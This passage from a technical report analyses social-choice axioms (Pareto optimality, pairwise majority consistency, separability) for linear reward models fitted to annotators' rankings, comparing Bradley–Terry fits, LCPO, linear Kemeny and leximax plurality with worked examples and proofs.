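The two voters rank a ≻ b ≻ c′ ≻ c, and the third ranks c′ ≻ c ≻ b ≻ a. All three put c′ above c, but the fit puts c above c′.

To find the fit, consider first a pair on which the voters split two to one. With g for the lead of the candidate that two of them prefer, the pair contributes

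$$h(g) = 2\ln(1+e^{-g}) + \ln(1+e^{g})$$

to the loss. On its own, this is smallest at g = ln 2, about 0.693. As ε shrinks, c′ merges with c, so a and b each face that position twice, and the fit minimises

$$h(r_a - r_b) + 2h(r_a) + 2h(r_b).$$

No solution gives all the pairs the lead of 0.693, because a's lead over c is the sum of its lead over b and b's lead over c. With σ for the logistic function, setting the two derivatives to zero gives

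$$\sigma(r_a)+\sigma(r_b)=\tfrac{4}{3}, \qquad \sigma(r_a-r_b)-2\sigma(r_b)=-\tfrac{2}{3},$$

and the solution is $r_a \approx 0.876$ and $r_b \approx 0.521$. Since $r_a = 2\theta_1+\theta_2$ and $r_b=\theta_1+\theta_2$, the parameter vector tends to about (0.355, 0.165). The reward of c′ is then ε(−0.355 + 0.0825), or about −0.273ε.

The unanimous vote loses because it has little effect on the sum. Ranking c′ level with c would require $\theta_2 = 2\theta_1$, and the best fit of that kind raises the penalties on the other pairs by about 0.016. The misranking raises the penalty on the three votes for c′ over c by only about 0.41ε compared with a tie, or 0.004 at ε = 0.01. It persists until ε reaches about 0.079, beyond which the three votes have enough weight to put c′ above c.

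Ge and colleagues cite a result that a Bradley–Terry fit without features, where rewards are unrestricted, ranks candidates by their Borda count. In this election a has 6 points, b and c′ have 5 each and c has 2, so this fit would place c′ level with b and far above c. With linear rewards, c′ can't be far above c, because the two have almost the same features.

The example needs a fourth candidate because, as Hollender and Kraiczy point out, a linear reward can produce any reward differences among three candidates in the plane that don't lie on a line. The features then don't constrain the fit, so with complete comparisons any finite minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss satisfies PO. PMC can still fail. In the five-voter election where the Borda count put b ahead of the majority's favourite a, a linear Bradley–Terry fit would also put b ahead.

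### How serious the violation is

Two candidates might easily lie very close together yet differ in a way that everyone judges alike, for example if one response is a copy of another with a wrong date corrected. The violation in the example is small by construction. At ε = 0.05 the two rewards differ by only about 0.005, which would hardly affect the training of a language model. The main worry is that θ points in a wrong direction, so it also misranks every other pair whose difference vector points the same way, including unlisted pairs that lie far apart.

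Nasipuri and colleagues measured violations on data from the Habermas Machine project, in which panels of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward with 768 features to 500 of these elections at a time. It reversed 2.24 per cent of the unanimous preferences on average. A method they developed that penalises violations directly reversed 0.44 per cent, so most of the reversals were avoidable with the same features. The reversals can't all be attributed to the effect the theorem describes, because the researchers also capped each weight at 1 in absolute value and stopped the optimiser after at most 100 steps, and either limit could have produced some of them.

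Hollender and Kraiczy show that limiting the length of the weight vector θ can cause a loss-based rule to violate the axioms with only one voter. In their example, a is at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−δ, δ) for a small δ. The voter has the parameter vector (0.5, 1), which gives a ≻ c ≻ b. If θ must have length 1, the comparisons of a with the other two dominate the loss, and the best θ points almost exactly along the first feature. For δ = 0.01 it is about (1, 0.004), which scores c below b and so reverses the voter's preference between them.

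Hollender and Kraiczy describe the bound as a budget. Long difference vectors, and directions in which many comparisons point, have more influence on how a loss-based rule allocates it. When voters disagree, no explicit bound is necessary, because each disputed pair adds a penalty that grows as the rewards move apart in either direction. In the four-candidate example, the disputed pairs limit θ to a length of about 0.39, and at that length the fit gains little from c′.

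Hollender and Kraiczy prove that PO can still fail when the reward model is made more flexible by allowing polynomial rewards of any fixed degree.

### Counting each majority once

The loss can instead ignore how many voters there are on each side. Ge and colleagues consider a version that charges one penalty for each pair on which the reward disagrees with the majority:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{maj}}(\theta) = \sum_{(a,b)\,:\,n_{a\succ b} > n/2} \ell\big(r_\theta(b)-r_\theta(a)\big)$$

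This guarantees PMC for any penalty, convex or not, that never decreases and falls below ℓ(0) somewhere. Suppose some θ produces a PMC ranking. Under that θ, the majority's choice in each pair has the higher reward. Scaling θ up without bound widens all these gaps, so every penalty approaches its lowest possible value. Any other ranking reverses at least one pair, and the penalty for that pair is at least ℓ(0). So only the PMC ranking can get arbitrarily close to the lowest total.

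In the four-candidate election, this loss produces the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c′ ≻ c, as both axioms require. The third voter's ballot no longer affects the ranking, because a majority outvotes it wherever they disagree.

The proof relies on scaling θ without limit. With a single voter, the majority-based loss is the same as the ordinary one, so it also violates PMC in Hollender and Kraiczy's example with a bounded θ. A developer who keeps the weights small, as is common in machine learning, would lose the PMC guarantee.

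### Why majority directions can't secure Pareto optimality

Rules that aren't based on losses can also fail PO. Social choice theorists call a rule C1 if its result depends only on which candidate wins each head-to-head vote, not on the number of votes. Copeland's rule is C1, and the majority-based loss gives a C1 rule if it breaks ties consistently. Ge and colleagues prove that no C1 rule satisfies PO when the result has to be linear.

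This conflict does not arise in an ordinary election. If every voter prefers a to b, then a beats b and also beats every candidate that b beats, since each voter who puts b above x also puts a above x. Candidate a therefore has the higher Copeland score, so Copeland's rule ranks a above b without checking whether the preference is unanimous. This works because the rule can always rank candidates by their scores. A linear rule must sometimes overrule a majority, so it has to distinguish unanimous majorities from the rest.

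The proof uses nine candidates with four features. Eight of them, $c_1^+, \dots, c_4^+$ and $c_1^-, \dots, c_4^-$, are the positive and negative unit vectors along the four axes. The ninth, $c^*$, lies at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5), inside their convex hull, so no linear reward can rank it first.

There are five voters. In pairwise majority votes, candidate $c^*$ beats all the others, and every positive candidate beats every negative one. Among the positive candidates, 1 beats 2 and 3, 2 beats 3 and 4, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1. These results are reversed among the negative candidates.

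Whatever ranking a C1 rule returns for these majorities, it must place some candidate above $c^*$. For each candidate that it could choose, there is a set of ballots with exactly the same majorities in which every voter prefers $c^*$ to that candidate. The ballots all have one form. A voter ranks one positive candidate first, $c^*$ second, then the other three positive candidates, and finally the negative ones in reverse order. The table gives only the order of the positive candidates, so 2134 stands for

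$$c_2^+ \succ c^* \succ c_1^+ \succ c_3^+ \succ c_4^+ \succ c_4^- \succ c_3^- \succ c_1^- \succ c_2^-.$$

| Candidate that the rule places above $c^*$ | Ballots under which this violates PO |
|---|---|
| $c_1^+$ | 2134, 3124, 3241, 4123, 4123 |
| $c_2^+$ | 1234, 1234, 3241, 3241, 4123 |
| $c_3^+$ | 1234, 1234, 2341, 2341, 4123 |
| $c_4^+$ | 1234, 1234, 2413, 2413, 3412 |

In the first row, nobody ranks $c_1^+$ first and every ballot ranks $c^*$ second, so all five voters prefer $c^*$ to $c_1^+$. The other rows work the same way. If the rule places a negative candidate above $c^*$, any of the four rows is enough. The voters are all linear. For example, the parameter vector (0.15, 1, 0.1, 0.05) produces the ballot 2134.

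A rule with access to the full ballots could give a correct output for each row. In the first row, for example, it could place $c_2^+$, $c_3^+$ or $c_4^+$ above $c^*$, because each has at least one supporter. But a C1 rule has the same input in all four rows, so it must give the same output, which is wrong in at least one of them.

The profile in this proof has no PMC ranking because it contains a cycle, in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1. Ge and colleagues' remark that the profile has a PMC ranking that isn't feasible therefore isn't quite right, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

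### Leximax Copeland subject to PO

Ge and colleagues propose leximax Copeland subject to PO (LCPO), a rule that adds the missing information to Copeland's rule. It fills the final ranking from the top down, giving each place to the candidate with the highest Copeland score among those that can still take it.

1. From the ballots, list every pair (a, b) such that all the voters prefer a to b. Compute each candidate's Copeland score, the number of rivals that it beats.
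2. Take the candidate with the highest score and test whether some linear reward ranks it first while respecting all the unanimous preferences. If none does, test the candidate with the next highest score, and so on.
3. Put the first candidate that passes in first place. Fill second place in the same way from the remaining candidates, with first place now fixed.
4. Continue until every place is filled. The solution of the last test is a parameter vector that produces the ranking.

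Each test is a linear program of the kind that checks whether a set of required orderings is linearly realizable. Suppose $c_1, \dots, c_k$ already occupy the first k places and the rule is testing c for the next one. The program looks for a θ with

$$\begin{aligned}
\langle\theta, x_{c_j} - x_{c_{j+1}}\rangle &\ge 1 && \text{for } j = 1,\dots,k-1,\\
\langle\theta, x_{c_k} - x_c\rangle &\ge 1, &&\\
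\langle\theta, x_c - x_y\rangle &\ge 1 && \text{for every other candidate } y \text{ still without a place},\\
\langle\theta, x_a - x_b\rangle &\ge 1 && \text{for every unanimous pair } (a,b).
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines do not apply to first place. The number of programs grows at most with the square of the number of candidates, so the whole procedure takes polynomial time.

In the four-candidate election, a has a Copeland score of 3, b has 2, c′ has 1 and c has 0. The parameter vector (1, 4) ranks them in this order, so every test succeeds at the first attempt and the result is a ≻ b ≻ c′ ≻ c.

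The previous section's election with three voters and seven candidates is a harder test. In it, a\* beats all six rivals but lies inside their convex hull. It scores 6, followed by $c_1^+$ with 5, $c_2^+$ with 4, $c_3^+$ with 3, $c_3^-$ with 2, $c_2^-$ with 1 and $c_1^-$ with 0. Every voter ranks a\* and the three positive candidates above the three negative ones.

The test of a\* for first place fails. The test of $c_1^+$ succeeds, since voter 1 ranks it first. For second place the rule returns to a\*, which passes because voter 1 ranks it second. The other places then follow the Copeland scores, and the result is

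$$c_1^+ \succ a^* \succ c_2^+ \succ c_3^+ \succ c_3^- \succ c_2^- \succ c_1^-.$$

This happens to be voter 1's own ballot. The balanced candidate a\* comes second, whereas ranking by the voters' average reward puts it fourth.

### What the rule guarantees

Ge and colleagues prove that LCPO satisfies PO, PMC, majority consistency and winner monotonicity. Majority consistency requires a rule to rank a candidate first if more than half of the voters do. Winner monotonicity requires a candidate that comes first in the result to stay first if a voter moves it up on their ballot.

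The rule satisfies PO because every test requires it. The rule could fail only if the tests ruled out every candidate for some place. That can't happen at the first place, because any voter's ballot is feasible and respects all the unanimous preferences. It can't happen later either, because each candidate already placed passed a test that found a complete ranking.

Suppose a feasible PMC ranking exists. Its first candidate beats all m − 1 others, its second beats m − 2, and so on down to 0, so the Copeland scores follow the ranking. The ranking also respects every unanimous preference, because a unanimous preference is a majority preference. Each test therefore succeeds at the first attempt.

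If more than half of the voters rank a candidate first, it beats every rival and so has the highest Copeland score. Any of those voters' ballots is a feasible ranking that respects unanimity and puts the candidate first, so majority consistency follows.

Winner monotonicity is a little harder to prove. Suppose a wins, and a voter then moves a up without changing the order of the other candidates. No rival's Copeland score rises, so no new candidate is tested before a. The candidates tested before a failed because of the features and the unanimous preferences. Those preferences remain unanimous, and the only possible new ones favour a, so the same candidates fail again. Any ranking with a first that passed the old tests also passes the new ones, since it already places a above every other candidate.

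The axiom that LCPO fails is separability, which requires that if a rule gives the same ranking for two separate groups of voters, it also gives that ranking for the combined group. Ge and colleagues give a counterexample with seven candidates, each with its own feature, so that every ranking is feasible and LCPO coincides with Copeland's rule. In a group of five voters, a has a Copeland score of 5 and b has 4. In a group of three, a has 6 and b has 5. The rule ranks a first and b second for each group, but b has the higher score when the groups are combined.

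This happens because Copeland scores ignore the size of majorities. In the first group, b beats a by four votes to one but loses narrowly to two other candidates. Adding the second group's votes turns those narrow defeats into victories, and b's majority over a is large enough to survive. A developer who split annotators into two batches could therefore get the same ranking from both batches but a different one from the pooled data.

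### Kemeny's rule and plurality over feasible rankings

Kemeny's rule avoids this problem by summing over voters. It returns the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots. Ge and colleagues define linear Kemeny as the same rule restricted to feasible rankings. It is a loss-based rule with a loss of 1 per disagreement, but this loss isn't convex, so the theorem about loss-based rules doesn't apply. Linear Kemeny satisfies PMC because a PMC ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, so no ranking can have fewer disagreements. It satisfies separability because a ranking's total disagreements with two groups of voters equal the sum of its disagreements with each group.

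But it fails PO, which Kemeny's rule satisfies in the classical setting. Ge and colleagues' counterexample has 20 candidates and seven features, and its features enforce a trade-off. Candidate 1 scores above candidate 2 exactly when $\theta_1 > \theta_2$. The other 18 form six groups of three, and each group has its standard order exactly when one further inequality holds:

$$\theta_2>\theta_3,\quad \theta_3>\theta_4,\quad \theta_4>\theta_5,\quad \theta_5>\theta_6,\quad \theta_6>\theta_7,\quad \theta_7>\theta_1.$$

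These six inequalities form a cycle with $\theta_1>\theta_2$, so no reward can satisfy all seven. If one of the six fails, the order of the corresponding group is reversed, which changes three pairs. The features differ so much in scale between groups that all the rankings considered here agree on pairs from different groups.

Each of the six voters satisfies $\theta_1>\theta_2$ and violates a different one of the other inequalities, which reverses a group of three pairs. If the collective ranking is voter 1's ballot, each of the other five voters disagrees with it on the three pairs that voter 1 reverses and the three in their own group, for a total of 30 disagreements. Any feasible ranking with candidate 1 above candidate 2 has at least this many. Ranking 2 above 1 creates one disagreement with each voter but allows all six groups to have their standard order. Each voter then disagrees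 on only three other pairs, those in their own group, so the total is 6 + 18 = 24. Linear Kemeny therefore ranks 2 above 1, although all six voters rank 1 above 2. Majority consistency also fails, because every voter ranks candidate 1 first.

Linear Kemeny subject to PO imposes the unanimous preferences, as LCPO does, so it satisfies PO, but it loses separability. On the six ballots above, it must rank 1 above 2, and the six voters' own rankings tie with 30 disagreements each. Suppose it returns voter 1's ranking. Ge and colleagues add a second group of three voters, two of whom share voter 1's ballot, while the third satisfies every inequality except $\theta_1>\theta_2$. The rule returns voter 1's ranking for this group too, with 4 disagreements. In the combined electorate of nine, one voter prefers 2 to 1, so the constraint disappears. Voter 1's ranking now has 34 disagreements, and the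 ranking with 2 above 1 has 24 + 8 = 32, so the rule returns the latter even though it returned voter 1's ranking for each group separately. This ranking puts candidate 2 first although eight of the nine voters rank candidate 1 first, so the rule also fails majority consistency.

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard in general. For linear Kemeny, Ge and colleagues offer only a brute-force search that scores every ranking and checks whether it is feasible.

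Leximax plurality also fills the places from the top, but it uses plurality scores, the number of voters who rank a candidate first. A candidate with the highest score can always take first place, since some voter's feasible ballot has it there. Ge and colleagues show that the rule satisfies majority consistency, winner monotonicity and separability. However, its scores ignore everything below first place on each ballot. In the four-candidate election, a has two first places, c′ has one, and b and c have none. After a, the rule tries c′ for second place, but no linear reward puts it there when ε is small. That leaves b and c, which are tied on zero. If the tie goes to c, the result is a ≻ c ≻ c′ ≻ b, which violates both PO and PMC.

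The results for all these rules are as follows, with a dash where the question remains unsettled here:

| Rule | PO | PMC | Majority consistency | Winner monotonicity | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry fit | no | no | no | – | – |
| Majority-based loss | no | yes | – | – | – |
| LCPO | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Linear Kemeny | no | yes | no | – | yes |
| Linear Kemeny subject to PO | yes | yes | no | – | no |
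| Leximax plurality | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

None of these rules combines PO with separability. Ge and colleagues leave open which sets of axioms are compatible when the result has to be linear. Separability is probably the easiest of the five to give up for a reward model, because a developer usually fits all the data at once, and an inconsistency between batches seems less serious than overruling a preference that every voter shares.

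### What the rule needs to know

The definition of LCPO assumes complete ballots, but no annotator could rank thousands of responses. Ge and colleagues reply that the rule needs only the majority's preference on each pair and the list of unanimous preferences. A developer can estimate both by asking a sample of voters about each pair.

This is more convincing for majorities than for unanimity. A sample usually gets a clear majority right but is more likely to get a narrow one wrong. If 55 per cent of people prefer a to b, most of a random sample of 101 people will prefer b to a about 16 per cent of the time. Such an error changes two Copeland scores by one point each, which may or may not affect the result.

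Unanimity is harder to establish, because a sample can't confirm that everyone shares a preference, only reveal that someone doesn't. If 80 per cent of people prefer a to b, five randomly chosen annotators will all prefer a about a third of the time. Mistaken entries in the list of unanimous preferences can do more damage than a wrong Copeland score. The tests are guaranteed to leave at least one candidate only if each voter's ballot satisfies the whole list, which may not hold if different people judged different pairs. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that when no linear reward satisfies the list, LCPO can't fill even the first place and returns nothing.

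This can easily happen in the seven-candidate election. Suppose a developer asks one randomly chosen voter about each pair and treats the answer as unanimous. Two of the three voters prefer a\* to any given positive candidate, so the answers place a\* above all three positive candidates with probability (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent. Every voter also places a\* above the negative candidates. The list then requires a\* to come first, which no linear reward allows. A developer can reduce the risk by including a pair only after many consistent answers. Leaving out a truly unanimous pair never makes the tests fail, but the result may violate PO on that pair.

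Ge and colleagues also suggest fitting a separate parameter vector to each voter's comparisons, using it to derive the voter's complete ranking, and running the rule on these rankings. Earlier projects on ethical decisions and algorithmic governance used this approach. Every derived ranking is feasible, so the list of unanimous preferences is always consistent. But the axioms then hold for the estimated preferences, and with hundreds of features, a few answers from each voter provide little information about their real preferences.

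LCPO is also computationally demanding. Running it on 2,000 candidates may require solving about two million linear programs, and Nasipuri and colleagues note that each one includes every unanimous pair as a constraint. Ge and colleagues report no experiments with the rule. They present their results as a theoretical framework for comparing methods, not an attempt to outperform existing ones.

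## Stating the axioms over the whole feature space

A rule such as LCPO satisfies PO and PMC for the candidates on its list, but a developer wants the reward to score responses outside that list too. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore restate both axioms for every pair of points in $\mathbb{R}^d$. The restated axioms are conditions on a parameter vector instead of a ranking, and they can conflict with the versions for a fixed list. Proofs and examples below without a cited source were worked out for this report.

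### Preferring a direction

Here $v_i$ is voter i's parameter vector and θ is the collective one. A linear voter's preference between a and b depends only on the direction of the difference vector a − b, so the voter has the same preference on every pair whose difference vector points the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore speak of a voter preferring a direction x.

Two answers from a voter determine a wedge of further preferences. A voter who prefers the directions x and y also prefers every combination λx + μy with non-negative weights that aren't both zero, because its inner product with the voter's vector is the same combination of two positive numbers.

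Their definitions, for voters with nonzero vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, are these:

- θ is Pareto optimal over $\mathbb{R}^d$ if, for every direction x with $\langle v_i, x\rangle > 0$ for all i, also $\langle\theta, x\rangle > 0$.
- θ is pairwise majority consistent over $\mathbb{R}^d$ if, for every direction x with $\langle v_i, x\rangle > 0$ for more than half of the voters, also $\langle\theta, x\rangle > 0$. A rule satisfies PMC if it returns such a vector whenever one exists.

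The words "whenever one exists" replace the feasibility condition in the list version. A unanimous preference is also a majority preference, so any vector that meets the second definition also meets the first.

Both definitions refer to the voters' vectors, not their ballots, which limits what any rule can guarantee. With a single voter, PO over $\mathbb{R}^d$ requires θ to be a positive multiple of $v_1$, since otherwise some direction has a positive inner product with $v_1$ but not with θ. With two or more features, a ballot on a finite list only confines $v_1$ to a cone of vectors that produce the same ballot. The rule returns the same θ for all of them, but θ can't be a positive multiple of two vectors that point in different directions. So no rule that uses only ballots on a finite list can guarantee PO over the whole space, even with one voter.

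### The cone of acceptable rewards

If the voters' vectors are known, PO over $\mathbb{R}^d$ has a simple description. Provided that at least one direction pleases every voter, θ satisfies the axiom exactly when

$$\theta = \lambda_1 v_1 + \dots + \lambda_n v_n \quad\text{with all } \lambda_i \ge 0 \text{ and not all zero.}$$

The vectors of this form, together with zero, make up the cone generated by the voters.

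The argument that weighted averages satisfy PO on a list works for any direction x that pleases everyone, so it gives one half of the proof.

The other half uses Farkas's lemma, a close relative of Gordan's theorem. If θ lies outside the cone, there is a vector z with $\langle v_i, z\rangle \ge 0$ for every voter and $\langle\theta, z\rangle < 0$. Some voters may be indifferent to z, so this doesn't yet violate PO. Let x\* be a direction that every voter strictly prefers. Then for any ε > 0, every voter strictly prefers z + εx\*, and if ε is small enough, its inner product with θ is still negative, so θ violates PO. The weights can't all be zero either, because then θ = 0 and its inner product with x\* is zero, while PO requires it to be positive.

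*Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) uses the lemma in nearly the same way for two groups that merge. Its "extended Pareto" axiom requires the merged group to strictly prefer a to b if one group does and the other doesn't prefer b. This holds exactly when the merged vector is a combination of the two groups' vectors with both weights positive. PO is weaker because it applies only when everyone strictly prefers a to b, so it allows weights of zero. Copying one voter's vector therefore satisfies PO over $\mathbb{R}^d$, so the axiom is only a minimal test of a reward and doesn't test fairness.

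The proviso matters because PO requires nothing when no direction x satisfies $\langle v_i, x\rangle > 0$ for every voter i. For example, if two voters have opposite vectors, every θ satisfies PO, including zero. By Gordan's theorem, no such direction exists when some non-negative weights, not all zero, make the voters' vectors sum to zero. If the vectors are linearly independent, there is always such a direction, because the equations $\langle v_i, x\rangle = 1$ have a solution.

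Cover's count of the answers that a linear reward can reproduce also applies to larger electorates, with the roles of voters and pairs exchanged. Suppose that each voter's vector comes independently from a continuous distribution in which v and −v are equally likely. The probability that all voters favor some common direction is then 1 for up to d voters and one half for 2d voters. With 768 features, 1,536 people with random opinions would therefore have a 50% chance of all favoring some common direction. Real annotators presumably agree more than people with random opinions would.

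The axiom also restricts θ more when the voters agree more. If all the voters have the same direction, the cone is a single ray, so θ is fixed up to its length. As the voters spread out, the cone widens and fewer directions are unanimous.

### Harsanyi's theorem in another setting

The cone resembles the weighted sum of utilities in Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states the theorem for a society that ranks lotteries over social states by the expected value of a social utility. The theorem's main condition, Pareto indifference, requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. A stronger Pareto condition makes the weights positive by also requiring society to prefer one lottery to another whenever someone does and nobody has the opposite preference. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that this stronger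 condition implies Pareto indifference.

The two results use the same mathematics. A lottery over m outcomes is a list of m probabilities, and its expected utility is the inner product of that list with the list of utilities. If the features are the probabilities, anyone who maximises expected utility is a linear voter.

But in Harsanyi's theorem, utility is linear in probabilities because individuals obey axioms about choice under risk, whereas linear social choice assumes that utility is linear in the coordinates of an embedding. A language model that samples its responses is a lottery over texts, so Harsanyi's theorem applies directly to people's preferences among models if those preferences obey the expected-utility axioms. Each text then has a utility, but there is no reason to expect that utility to be linear in the text's embedding.

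Pareto indifference is also a different condition from PO. It requires only that θ be a linear combination of the voters' vectors, and the weights can be negative. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* observes that if individual preferences are diverse enough, every possible social preference is such a combination. In a space of d features, Pareto indifference therefore rules out no θ once d voters have linearly independent vectors. PO can still be restrictive in this case. With one voter on each positive axis, it excludes every θ with a negative weight, which leaves only one in $2^d$ of all directions. For two voters with opposite vectors v and −v, Pareto indifference is stricter, because it accepts only multiples of v while PO accepts every θ.

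Neither theorem determines the weights. An individual's expected-utility preferences determine a utility function only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, and a linear voter's preferences determine the direction of $v_i$ but not its length. Doubling $v_i$ and halving $\lambda_i$ leaves $\lambda_i v_i$ unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until we decide how to compare the voters' utilities.

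One might also want to allow small violations. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) considers requiring society to respect a shared preference only if each individual i gains at least some threshold $\epsilon_i$. For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, the social utility is then a non-negatively weighted sum plus an error term whose bound depends on the thresholds. Over all of $\mathbb{R}^d$ this tolerance has no effect, because any difference vector that benefits every voter can be scaled up until all the gains exceed their thresholds. A nonzero θ must therefore still lie in the cone. A tolerance could make sense for the embeddings of actual texts, which can't be scaled up indefinitely, but a developer would have to set a threshold for each voter, and that again requires comparing their utilities.

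### How far a guarantee on a list extends

An example with two voters, whose vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), shows how the two versions of PO differ. The list contains only a and b, and c is a new response.

| Candidate | Feature vector | Voter (1, 0) | Voter (0, 1) | θ = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c (new) | (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 1 | −0.7 |

Both voters prefer a to b, and θ ranks a above b, so it satisfies PO on the list. Both voters also prefer c to b, but θ ranks c last.

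On this list, PO requires only that $\theta_1+\theta_2$ be positive, which is true of half of all directions. Over the whole plane, it requires both weights to be non-negative, which is true of a quarter. So half of the directions that satisfy PO on the list reverse a unanimous preference elsewhere in the plane.

Listing more pairs narrows the gap, but no finite list closes it. If the list also contained pairs with difference vectors (0.1, 1) and (1, 0.1), the acceptable directions would span about 101 degrees instead of 180, compared with 90 for the cone itself, and (3, −1) would fail. Every unanimous difference vector (p, q) has positive entries, so for any finite list we can choose a δ > 0 smaller than every listed ratio p/q. Then θ = (1, −δ) ranks all the listed pairs correctly but reverses the unanimous preference for (δ/2, 1) over the origin. The same holds whenever there are at least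 two features and every voter prefers some common direction, because we can move θ slightly outside the cone without changing how it ranks any finite list of unanimous pairs.

A list may also contain no unanimous pair. If the two voters compare only (2, 0) and (0, 1), they disagree, so every θ satisfies PO on the list, even (−1, −1), which reverses every unanimous preference in the plane.

This limits the guarantee of any rule that returns a ranking. The LCPO rule of Ge and colleagues chooses a ranking, and a linear program then finds a θ in the cone of vectors that produce it. For the table above, the program's only constraint is $\theta_1 + \theta_2 \ge 1$, which both (3, −1) and (1, 1) satisfy.

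A ranking does settle some new pairs. By Farkas's lemma, they are exactly those whose difference vector is a non-negative combination of the difference vectors between neighbours in the ranking. In Micha's example, the order A ≻ B ≻ C settled that E is better than D, because

$$x_E - x_D = (1,0,-1) = \tfrac{1}{20}(x_A - x_B) + \tfrac{1}{10}(x_B - x_C).$$

If the ranking does not determine the order of a pair of candidates, the cone contains some vectors that score the first candidate higher and some that score the second higher.

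When there are many features, a ranking of the listed candidates can leave most dimensions of θ undetermined. The difference vectors among 100 candidates span at most 99 dimensions, so with 768 features, the space orthogonal to all of them has at least 669 dimensions. Adding a vector from this orthogonal space to θ changes no reward difference on the list, but it can reverse the order of any new pair whose difference vector has a component in that space, even if all the voters agree on that pair.

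### Median voters

Whether PMC can be satisfied over the whole space depends much more on the number of features. With two features, suppose that three voters' vectors lie within a half-plane. The vector in the middle then satisfies PMC. A majority for direction x has at least two voters, so it includes either the middle voter or both outer voters. In the second case the middle voter agrees too, because the middle vector is a positive combination of the outer ones. The same argument works for any odd number of voters, with the median voter in place of the middle one.

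If the three voters don't fit in a half-plane, there may be no such vector. Suppose they are 120 degrees apart. Any two of them favor the direction opposite the third, so PMC requires θ to have a positive inner product with all three opposite directions. This is impossible because those directions sum to zero, so their inner products with θ do too.

With three or more features, PMC fails for any three voters with linearly independent vectors, however similar their opinions. Linear independence means that one can choose a direction, up to scaling, by specifying how much each voter gains or loses from it. Choose three as follows:

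| Direction | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| y | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| z | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| x + y + z | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each of x, y and z is preferred by two of the three voters, so PMC requires θ to have a positive inner product with all of them, and hence with their sum. But every voter dislikes the sum, so PMC also requires θ to have a negative inner product with it, which is impossible.

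Taking the median of each weight separately can violate even PO. For voters at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the result is the zero vector, which fails the axiom.

For larger odd numbers of voters, a vector θ that satisfies PMC must point the same way as some voter's vector. Otherwise, some hyperplane through θ would miss every voter who doesn't point exactly opposite to θ, and tilting it slightly would put θ on one side and a majority of voters on the other. If exactly one voter lies along the line of θ, every hyperplane through θ that misses the other voters must divide them equally. With three or more features, the hyperplane can turn around θ, and whenever one voter changes sides, another must cross in the opposite direction at the same moment. The other voters must therefore form pairs on exactly opposite sides of θ.

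This is the counterpart of Plott's 1967 theorem about policies in a space of several dimensions. For no majority to want to change a policy, the directions in which voters would like to move it must generally cancel in opposite pairs. Grandmont (1978), in *Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule*, gave a positive result for intermediate preferences, which include linear ones. As Demange (2011) explains in *Majority relation and median representative ordering*, preferences are intermediate if a person whose characteristics lie between those of two others agrees with them wherever they agree with each other. Grandmont showed that if some characteristic is a total median, meaning that every hyperplane through it divides the population into equal halves, the majority's preferences on every pair of alternatives match those of a person with that characteristic.

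Demange adds that in several dimensions a population typically has no total median, and that a change in one person's preferences is typically enough to create majority cycles. Her extension replaces the continuous space with characteristics arranged on a network such as a tree, where a suitable median always exists. This extension doesn't help linear voters over the whole of $\mathbb{R}^d$. Where the tree branches, one vector would have to be a positive combination of each pair of its three neighbours, which is impossible if all four have different directions. The tree must therefore be an unbranched line, and all the vectors on it lie in one plane.

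With hundreds of features, PMC over $\mathbb{R}^d$ therefore hardly ever applies to a group of annotators, and when it doesn't apply, every rule satisfies it. The important exception is a majority whose members all share one direction. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the axiom is desirable there. If a fraction $p$ of the votes comes from $v_1$ and the rest from $v_2$, PMC requires a rule to return the direction of $v_1$ when $p$ is just above one half and that of $v_2$ when it is just below. They suggest that interpolating between the two would be preferable in many applications. PO allows this, since $p v_1 + (1-p)v_2$ lies in the cone.

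### Majorities on the list against unanimity elsewhere

The three directions in the table also reveal a conflict between the two levels at which one can state the axioms. Take voters at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that each candidate's features are the rewards it gives the three voters, and list four candidates:

| Candidate | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Sum | θ = (−1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
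| a | 6 | 2 | −14 | −6 | 6 |
| b | 5 | 5 | −15 | −5 | 5 |
| c | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On every pair, two of the three voters agree with the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, and the voters are never unanimous. The last column shows that this ranking is feasible. So PMC on the list requires a rule to return it, and PO on the list allows it.

Now consider any θ that produces this ranking. It prefers a to b, c to d and b to d, so it has a positive inner product with

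$$(x_a - x_b) + (x_c - x_d) + \tfrac15 (x_b - x_d) = (1,-3,1)+(-3,1,1)+(1,1,-3) = (-1,-1,-1).$$

A new candidate at (1, 1, 1) gives every voter a reward of 1, and every voter prefers it to d, but θ must score it below d.

Every rule that satisfies PMC on a fixed list therefore violates PO over the whole feature space for some electorates. These rules include LCPO, the majority-based loss and both versions of linear Kemeny. Choosing a different θ within the ranking's cone can't prevent this, because every vector in the cone violates PO in these cases. A developer who wants a rule to respect unanimous preferences among new responses has to give up PMC on the list, at least when the two conflict.

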